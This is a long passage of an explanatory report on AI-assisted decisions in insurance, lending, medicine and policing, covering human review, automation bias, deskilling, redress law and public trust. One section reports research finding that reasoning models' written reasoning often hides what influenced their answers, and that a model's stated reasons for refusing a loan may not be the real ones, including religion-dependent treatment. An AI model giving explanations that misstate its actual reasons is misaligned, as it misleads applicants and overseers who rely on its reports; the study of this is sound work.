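An economic shock can change everyone's circumstances at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who observed that lenders' increasingly similar methods of assessing credit failed badly when the economy changed. A model trained on data from good years may treat a missed payment as a sign of carelessness, but in a recession people often miss payments because a factory has closed.

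When several institutions rent the same model, an update can change all their decisions on the same day. A customer can ask the supplier to freeze the version it tested. This prevents unexpected changes, but a frozen model also misses corrections and becomes less suited to the people it serves. The supplier could instead release the update to one institution first and wait for the results before updating the others.

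## Does a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but they also accept many wrong answers and reject some right ones. When the AI is better at a task than the reviewer, the two together usually do worse than the AI alone. Institutions can still have good reasons to keep a person involved, because catching errors is only one of a reviewer's jobs.

### What a reviewer is for

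An insurer's doctor who reviews a software system's refusal of an MRI scan may have to correct errors, such as an overlooked receipt for physiotherapy. The doctor may also have to use discretion if the software applied the rule correctly but nobody considered a situation like the patient's when writing it. For example, she may care for a disabled son whom she can't lift until she gets treatment for her back. The doctor also takes responsibility for the decision by signing it, so the patient knows who is accountable.

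A reviewer needs the original records and time to read them in order to correct errors, and permission to depart from the policy in order to use discretion. A reviewer who has neither but must still sign takes the blame for a decision they had no real chance to change. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, a clinician must make every decision to refuse, but that requirement alone does not guarantee the clinician the time or freedom to do more than sign.

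Discretion is probably the hardest of these jobs to give to software. In a case study of lending, the German research institute HIIG calls human judgement indispensable when a case is ambiguous. But discretion can also allow prejudice to affect decisions. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a recommendation to release a defendant when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was White.

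### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose that an AI system decides 1,000 cases and a reviewer reads them all. The reviewer catches 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions. The table shows what happens with two systems, one of which makes five times as many errors as the other:

| | AI errs in 50 cases | AI errs in 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that the reviewer catches | 20 | 4 |
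| AI errors that remain | 30 | 6 |
| Correct decisions that the reviewer overturns | 19 | about 20 |
| **Errors after review** | **49** | **about 26** |

The reviewer reads 1,000 files to remove one error when checking the weaker system's work, but more than doubles the number of errors when checking the better system's.

If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(1 − *e*). Review reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *w* / (*c* + *w*), a threshold of about 4.8% here. As AI improves, reviewers therefore have to overturn fewer of its correct decisions for review to help. With a system that errs in 1% of cases, this reviewer would reduce errors only by overturning fewer than about four in every 1,000 correct decisions.

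The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose that each of the AI's errors denies someone cancer treatment, while each decision the reviewer wrongly overturns makes the insurer pay for treatment that the patient didn't need. If a denial does ten times as much harm as an unneeded treatment, the better system's ten errors do 100 units of harm without review, and the total with review is about 80. Review reduces the total harm as long as a denial is more than about five times as harmful. An insurer can also let reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals, so that they cannot take treatment away from anyone.

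It also assumes that the reviewer stays just as alert as errors become rarer. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, a known problem in airport baggage screening. If the reviewer of the better system caught only 20% of its errors, about 28 would remain.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine, can make a reviewer follow wrong advice or overlook something the machine did not flag. Experiments with radiologists have found both errors, and some police officers have followed wrong face recognition matches.

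In one of them, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results:

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
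|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of real screening software, and no patient's health depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that specialists can be misled, but not of how often this happens in a clinic.

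A missing warning can mislead reviewers too. Sánchez also describes a test in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The test was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

Wrong advice may mislead doctors whatever its source. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

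### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also trust AI too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Clinicians in Kenya, for example, often ignored sound advice from AI Consult.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI tool's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with the tool.

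By the paper's count, the tool was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors gave the right final answer in 31 of those, about a third. But they gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the tool was right, about 10%. In total, the doctors made 128 errors, compared with 92 for the tool alone. In most of the 67 decisions, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and ignored the tool's correction.

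The sources cited by the tool made a large difference. When doctors had the right answer and the tool had the wrong one, they gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the tool, and in 2 of 25 if they did not. Sources also helped doctors accept good advice, raising the share who corrected their own mistakes from 34% to 77%. A hospital that buys a tool because it cites its sources should therefore test whether those sources support its answers. The tool ran on an open model, Llama 4 Scout. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes of this kind, though the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

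### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
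| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but where the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person made the results worse. In one experiment in the analysis, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they managed 69%. When people classified photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and the AI again scored 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

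These experiments predate most work with large language models, but newer studies have found similar results. In a trial of 50 doctors that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap in *From Tool to Teammate*. They gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the doctor's and pointed out where the two differed. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87% to 90%, which was not significantly better than either group of doctors using it. Better design can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy, but the doctors did not clearly improve on the AI alone.

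In *RareLens*, a 2026 study of rare diseases, AI advice substantially improved doctors' performance, but they again did worse than the model alone. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. If Vaccaro's pattern holds, human review will reduce accuracy more as models become better relative to their reviewers. In Microsoft's test, for example, the AI far outperformed the doctors on the journal cases, so giving a doctor the final decision might well have made the results worse.

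However, these experiments usually give the person and the AI the same information. A doctor on a ward can notice that a patient is confused, or call another hospital for a missing blood test result. Review should help most when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, and a test based on written cases can't measure that benefit.

People and AI can also do well together when neither reviews the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in 2,100 written cases. Combining answers from several people and several models gave more accurate diagnoses than either group alone, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. This approach suits difficult diagnoses better than routine decisions, since paying several doctors to judge every case is expensive.

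### Can reviewers correct discrimination?

The European Commission's research centre tested whether human oversight stops a biased system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed in an earlier task.

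Some participants decided without AI. Others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants more cautious, and they followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

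Participants did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. They still absorbed some of the AI's bias, and whichever system they used, they were more likely to choose the sort of applicant they had said they preferred.

The choices were artificial and the sums of money were small, but interviews with 13 participants suggest real workplaces could be worse. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even if they conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also said they seldom learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

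*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an American experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make pretrial decisions with and without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and under some conditions it widened the racial gap in them. A single reviewer will also struggle to notice discrimination, because it often appears only when someone compares hundreds of cases.

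### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at the work itself. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors using such software found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

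*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some from the three months before the centres introduced AI and the rest from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

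The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may explain the result. The patients in the later group were slightly younger, for example, although the researchers adjusted for age. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

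A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
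| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before, although some of the inexperienced doctors performed few procedures in the last phase.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once the software is gone. That would reassure a hospital that drops its AI more than one that uses it daily and has to work without it during a computer failure.

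Both studies followed doctors who had already learned to do colonoscopies without AI. Trainees who have always had AI may be a bigger worry, because they might never acquire the skill to review its output, but neither study tested this.

### What makes review work better

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its answer. This does not always improve their decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to doctors' overall scores, but those who saw the AI's view first did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the AI performs better than the doctor, a doctor who has already committed to a wrong answer may be harder to correct.

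The AI also needs to reach its answer independently. Everett's system had instructions to form its own view before considering the doctor's. But when it could see the doctor's answers, it repeated all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first, The Brighter Side of News reports. A hospital that wants a real second opinion should keep the doctor's answer from the AI until both have finished. Recording the doctor's first answer would also reveal any gradual loss of the doctor's skill.

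Sending reviewers only the uncertain cases lets them spend longer on each one. Suppose that 30 of the weaker system's 50 errors fall among the 200 cases it is least certain about. If the reviewer reads only those 200, catches 40% of the errors in them and overturns 2% of the correct decisions, about 41 errors remain, compared with 49 after a full review. If the extra time raises the catch rate to 60%, about 35 remain. The other 20 errors are among cases that nobody reads, so the institution also needs to check a random sample of those cases.

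The Swedish breast-screening trial kept the second radiologist for the riskiest images, and it is the best real evidence for directing people's attention in this way. But at least one radiologist still read every image, so the trial does not show that low-risk images need no human reader. The method also depends on the AI giving low confidence to the cases it gets wrong, which language models often fail to do.

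Planting errors can keep reviewers alert and show how many mistakes they catch. Airports do this by inserting false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. An insurer could mix 50 deliberately wrong decisions into a year's files and remove them before they affected anyone. If a reviewer caught 20, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, though with so few tests the true rate could be from about 27% to 54%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. Catching an obvious fake, such as a child's dose for an adult, is weak evidence that a reviewer would notice a plausible mistake.

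Reviewers also need enough time, because people check less when checking is hard work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Employers can reduce that effort as well as allow more time. If the software links each claim to the exact line in a patient's record, for example, a doctor can check it in seconds. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is much easier than doing the whole task.

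Having more time does little for reviewers who are afraid to disagree with the AI, and a target like the one UnitedHealth's managers set for nursing-home stays would discourage almost anyone from disagreeing. The professionals in the European experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Employers could provide that guidance, protect staff who override the AI in good faith, and tell them later whether they were right. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with the AI and testing how well they work without it, though nobody has yet shown that this makes patients safer. A very low rate of disagreement could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would help an employer tell which.

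## Who answers for a wrong decision, and how can it be challenged?

An institution is usually responsible for the decisions it makes with AI, but it rarely has to answer for a mistake unless the affected person discovers it. Human review can make a decision harder to challenge. In the UK and the European Union, the main rights to challenge an automated decision depend on how little human involvement there was, so the affected person may lose those rights because someone reviewed the decision, even if the reviewer missed a mistake. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that gaps in regulation will leave people harmed by AI without redress.

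### Four steps to a remedy

To overturn a wrong decision, a person may have to find out that software was involved, get the reasons, reach someone with the power to change the result, and obtain a remedy. People drop out at every step. In this invented example, an insurer's software wrongly refuses treatment to 1,000 patients:

| Step | Patients who get this far |
|---|---|
| Find out that software was involved | 500 |
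| Get a reason specific enough to dispute | 250 |
| Reach someone who can change the result | 100 |
| Win | 60 |

If the insurer made its appeals fairer, so that 90 of the 100 remaining patients won, 910 of the original 1,000 would still have the wrong result. Telling all 1,000 about the software would double the number who win, to 120, if the later steps stayed the same. The lawsuit over nH Predict describes a similar pattern, in which most appeals succeed but hardly anyone appeals.

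Some patients can win an appeal without knowing about the software, for example by sending a missing receipt. Knowing about it matters most when the software misread correct records or treats a whole group badly.

### Finding out about the AI

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires organisations that make a significant decision about someone "based solely on automated processing" to give that person information about the decision. The rules cover only decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". They took full effect on 5 February 2026.

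Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the legal reform charity JUSTICE, described the resulting gap in oral evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). She said that when AI and a human both contribute to a decision, the person affected has no matching right to know. Police also do not have to tell a suspect that face recognition contributed to an arrest, so someone in Alvi Choudhury's position depends on the force to volunteer the information.

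California's privacy regulator has taken a similar approach to the UK's. From January 2027, many businesses there must give notice before they use software that wholly or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about matters such as loans, education and healthcare. The rules have large exemptions for data that other financial and medical privacy laws cover.

UK government bodies are also supposed to publish records of the algorithms they use. Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the committee that many uses are missing and that publication should be required by law. Few people would search a complete register after a refusal, so it would mainly help journalists and charities, who could use it to find faults that affect thousands of people.

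### Getting the reasons

US law gives people who are refused credit an unusually clear right to know why. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Citing its internal standards or a low score isn't enough, and the reasons must describe factors that it actually considered. The Earnest case involved this duty, because Massachusetts alleged that the lender's notices were inaccurate.

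A phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had to explain in understandable terms how it had used the customer's data. The agency might meet this requirement by showing how different data would have changed the result, but not by simply providing a complex formula. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

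The UK Act requires "information about decisions" but does not say how much. Ministers can add detail through further regulations.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

An auditor can use arithmetic to check the reasons given for a scoring model's decision. Suppose a lender requires 600 points and an applicant has 580. If halving her card debt would add 35 points and another year in her job would add 5, the debt is the better explanation for the refusal.

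A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by predicting the next words. Its training text contains many human justifications, so it can write a convincing reason for refusing a loan. But nothing in this process guarantees that the reason matches the calculation that led to the refusal. One example is the loan applications in which Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt differently depending on the applicant's religion.

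In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked for cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer models' reasoning may mention such hints more often.

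A lender can test an explanation by removing the stated reason and running the application again several times. If the model still refuses an applicant after her debt is removed from the application, the debt alone did not cause the refusal. This test can disprove an explanation, but it cannot find every influence on the decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision.

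A US lender that copies a language model's explanation into a refusal letter may therefore give reasons that the model did not use. In a safer design, the language model would only extract facts, such as income and debts, and a scoring rule that the lender can explain would make the decision. The model could still misread a payslip, but the applicant could see the wrong figure and correct it.

### Reaching a person who can change the result

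The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

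The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that this right did not apply to its scores, because it only calculated them and banks made the decisions. The case began when a woman was refused a loan and asked SCHUFA to explain her score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could have said that it did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA could have said that it had not made the decision.

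The same reasoning could apply to an AI company whose recommendations a hospital or insurer almost always follows. It is less helpful when a reviewer sometimes disagrees, because a court would have to decide how much influence is enough.

The UK used to have the same general ban. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the 2025 Act replaced it with rules permitting automated decisions if there are safeguards. People must be able to make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

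An insurer must provide the safeguards for automated decisions unless a human was meaningfully involved. If the insurance employee who has just over a minute to confirm each refusal counts as meaningfully involved, the patient loses those safeguards. The insurer is the first to judge whether the involvement was meaningful, and a patient who doesn't know about the software has little chance of disputing that judgement. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed* (2026), a summary of its findings, that the mere presence of a human is not enough. The Act lets ministers define "meaningful" involvement by regulation, so they could set minimum conditions, such as access to the full file and authority to overrule the software.

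Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as avoiding harm to an investigation. An officer must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. But a suspect who doesn't know about the decision can't supply an alibi that would show it was wrong.

### Obtaining a remedy

Winning an appeal does not always repair the damage, as the delays in the WISeR pilot show. People usually have to go to court to get compensation.

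In the UK, a person can ask a court to review a public body's decision, but this is slow and expensive, and it is not available against a private bank. Lefley told the committee that there had been only one such case about police face recognition, even though the technology is widely used.

A new EU directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective AI diagnostic system, for example, will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence. Courts will be able to order the maker to disclose evidence. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so a student who loses a university place or a borrower who is refused a loan cannot claim under it.

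Discrimination is especially hard for one person to prove, because the evidence lies in other people's cases. *Written evidence (RAI0087)* (2026), a submission to the committee, proposes a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination, which would require the institution to show that its system had not discriminated. UK equality law already shifts the burden once a claimant has presented facts that suggest discrimination, but a claimant may need the institution's data to present those facts. A full reversal would probably bring some weak claims, but it would also give institutions a strong reason to test their systems and keep the results.

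### Discrimination that nobody intended

The US federal government has retreated from rules against unintentional discrimination, known in law as disparate impact. These rules let people challenge a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. Most of the biased software in the four sectors discriminates in this way.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest possible priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on equal access to credit. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rule, which had covered the police forces and other bodies it funds.

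An executive order can't repeal a statute. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and states can enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

Some states also regulate insurers' use of AI directly. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. Its detailed rules first covered life insurers and later car and health insurers. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed clinician make any decision that a treatment is not medically necessary.

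### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that scores exams or assesses borrowers. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and design for human oversight. Institutions that use them must assign competent people to oversee them and tell the people affected that a system is being used, even when an employee makes the final decision. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system.

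These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for education, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use on the new date will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A private bank could therefore launch a credit model in November 2027 and run it for years outside these rules. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change.

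The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The new regulation postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so this right probably has little practical use until December 2027, even though the regulation does not explicitly postpone it.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Companies can reasonably say that they need to know how to comply before the duties begin. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. The delay leaves students and borrowers without a right to be told about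 the AI for another 16 months when a person makes the final decision.

### Developer, institution or professional?

Several parties can contribute to one wrong decision. Take an insurer that wrongly refuses an MRI scan:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The model misread a clear letter | The developer |
| The developer changed the model without telling the insurer | The developer |
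| The insurer set the threshold too high | The insurer |
| The insurer gave its doctor one minute per file | The insurer |
| The doctor saw the mistake and signed anyway | The doctor |

The law does not always divide responsibility this way. According to the Joint Committee, UK law mostly applies at the point of use, and large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to their customers, who often have less power and are not in the best position to find or prevent faults. A clinic's contract might limit the developer's liability to a year's fees, say £50,000. If a patient harmed by a faulty model then wins £2 million in damages, the clinic would have to pay the other £1.95 million.

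Insurance may not cover the cost of a wrong decision. Hooper told the committee that US insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities because they could not calculate the risk. She argued that taxpayers end up paying when the customer is a public body.

Developers reply that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model and don't control a customer's data, threshold or staffing. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, largely supports them in a July 2026 statement. It found that such developers will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026). This defence should weaken as researchers document more harms. Once they have published evidence that language models suggest higher mortgage rates for Black applicants, for example, a developer can hardly call that harm unforeseeable.

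Institutions argue in turn that they can't inspect a model they rent or negotiate with a supplier many times their size. This argument is persuasive for a village school but less so for a national bank, which can demand test results and refuse to buy without them. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing liability. Relying on contracts favours whichever side has more bargaining power.

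The taskforce says that a professional may be liable for using AI negligently, and also for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. A doctor could therefore be at fault for accepting bad advice from an AI or for working without its good advice, although experiments show that doctors often can't tell good advice from bad.

The taskforce concludes that English law can resolve most disputes without a special AI law. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the available remedies, including claims for breach of contract, negligence and defective products. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out that the taskforce's statement is guidance and does not bind the courts. The taskforce may well be right that a court could find the responsible party, but the committee objects that many people never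 reach a court because they don't know AI was involved or can't afford a lawyer.

### The committee's proposals and the government's silence

The Joint Committee wants a dedicated AI law that places duties on every company in the supply chain, according to its role and the seriousness of the risk. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before release. Institutions would have to disclose any use of AI that significantly affects people and explain its purpose. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations.

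The committee also proposes a single AI regulator with powers to punish wrongdoing. At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), and none is dedicated to it. Existing regulators understand their own sectors better than a new body would. But Lefley said the 43 police forces in England and Wales can each use AI under different policies and accuracy standards. She favoured keeping the sector regulators and adding a new authority to find gaps between them.

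Before the report, ministers defended the existing system. Baroness Lloyd said in a written answer on 9 March 2026 that the UK already complied with its human rights obligations (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2026). The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November, but it had not appeared when campaigners wrote to the prime minister that month to complain (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026).

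### Reporting incidents

Individual complaints are a poor way to find a fault in a shared model. In the earlier example, all five lenders refused the same 5,000 people. If one in 200 of those people complained, each to a lender chosen at random, each lender would receive about five complaints and might treat them as isolated cases. A regulator that received all 25 could see that they concerned the same model.

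The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Such incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious injuries. But this duty also depends on the postponed high-risk rules. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, along with inadequate liability and redress.

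Incidents are easier to define in a hospital than in a bank. A death after a missed diagnosis is obvious, while a wrongful loan refusal looks like any other refusal. Instead of incidents, lenders could report how many AI-assisted decisions they reverse, and why. A sudden rise in reversals at several lenders would give the regulator a reason to investigate.

When an institution finds a fault, it should look for everyone it affected. Massachusetts did this with its wrongly scored essays, so pupils did not have to appeal one by one. A similar duty for insurers and banks would help people at every step in the table at the start of this section, including those who never knew software was involved.

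### Deciding whether to use AI at all

An institution can avoid some of these disputes by not buying the system. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many US state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits and go straight to how to introduce it, without first asking whether it is appropriate.

Wisconsin, for example, could help whole schools instead of scoring each pupil's risk of dropping out. Pupils would then have no individual predictions to contest.

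Refusing AI also harms patients where doctors are scarce, which is why Utah waived its licensing rules. The fair comparison for AI is with both the service people get now and the best simple improvement to it, such as hiring more staff or dropping an unnecessary approval.

Hooper suggested to the committee that governments try AI on those with the power to complain, such as companies in the commercial courts, before using it on welfare claimants. Companies have lawyers who would find many of the faults quickly. A system that passed this test could still fail a claimant with incomplete records and poor English, so governments would need to test it again before using it for benefits.

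## Do these failures erode public trust?

Experiments suggest that people hold one AI system's mistake against other AI systems, and against the agencies that use them. Surveys show that the public is wary of AI and has probably grown warier. It is much less clear how much the real failures in hospitals, banks, schools and police forces have reduced trust, because trust was also changing for other reasons.

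Trust in AI and trust in the institution using it can change independently. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) defines trust in AI as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system, for example by relying on its output or sharing personal data, in the expectation that it will work well. A patient can trust her hospital but not its software. When the A-level algorithm failed, pupils could blame the formula, the regulator that chose it, or both. Whether an AI system or an institution deserves trust depends on how well it performs, which opinion polls cannot establish.

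### What people say about AI in each sector

Gillespie's team at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries how willing they were to trust AI, either in general or in a particular use. For healthcare, 52% were willing to trust it, compared with 42% for human resources. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the countries, perhaps because people trust doctors.

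The study found that 35% of people were unwilling to trust AI and another 19% were neither willing nor unwilling. The university's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, incorrectly reports that more than half are unwilling.

In the UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covers 3,513 people, who answered in October and November 2024. For each of eight uses, they rated how beneficial it was and, separately, how much it concerned them:

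| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Saw it as beneficial | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose language models | 61% | 63% | 47% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |
| Deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |

Many people evidently see the same use of AI as both beneficial and worrying. Most (86%) thought using it to estimate cancer risk from a scan was beneficial. The most common worry about software that assesses whether someone will repay a loan was that it would not account for individual differences (59%), but 44% thought it less likely than people to discriminate.

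Concern about police face recognition was higher among Black people (57%) and Asian people (52%) than in the whole population, though the Black sample was small (198 people). The software that UK police use produces more false matches for both groups, so their extra concern is reasonable, and a publicity campaign would be the wrong response to it.

American polls are more recent but provide less evidence about particular institutions. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slow. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still trust their bank. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more relevant. It found that more Americans expect harm than good from AI in education, and that they are divided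 about healthcare.

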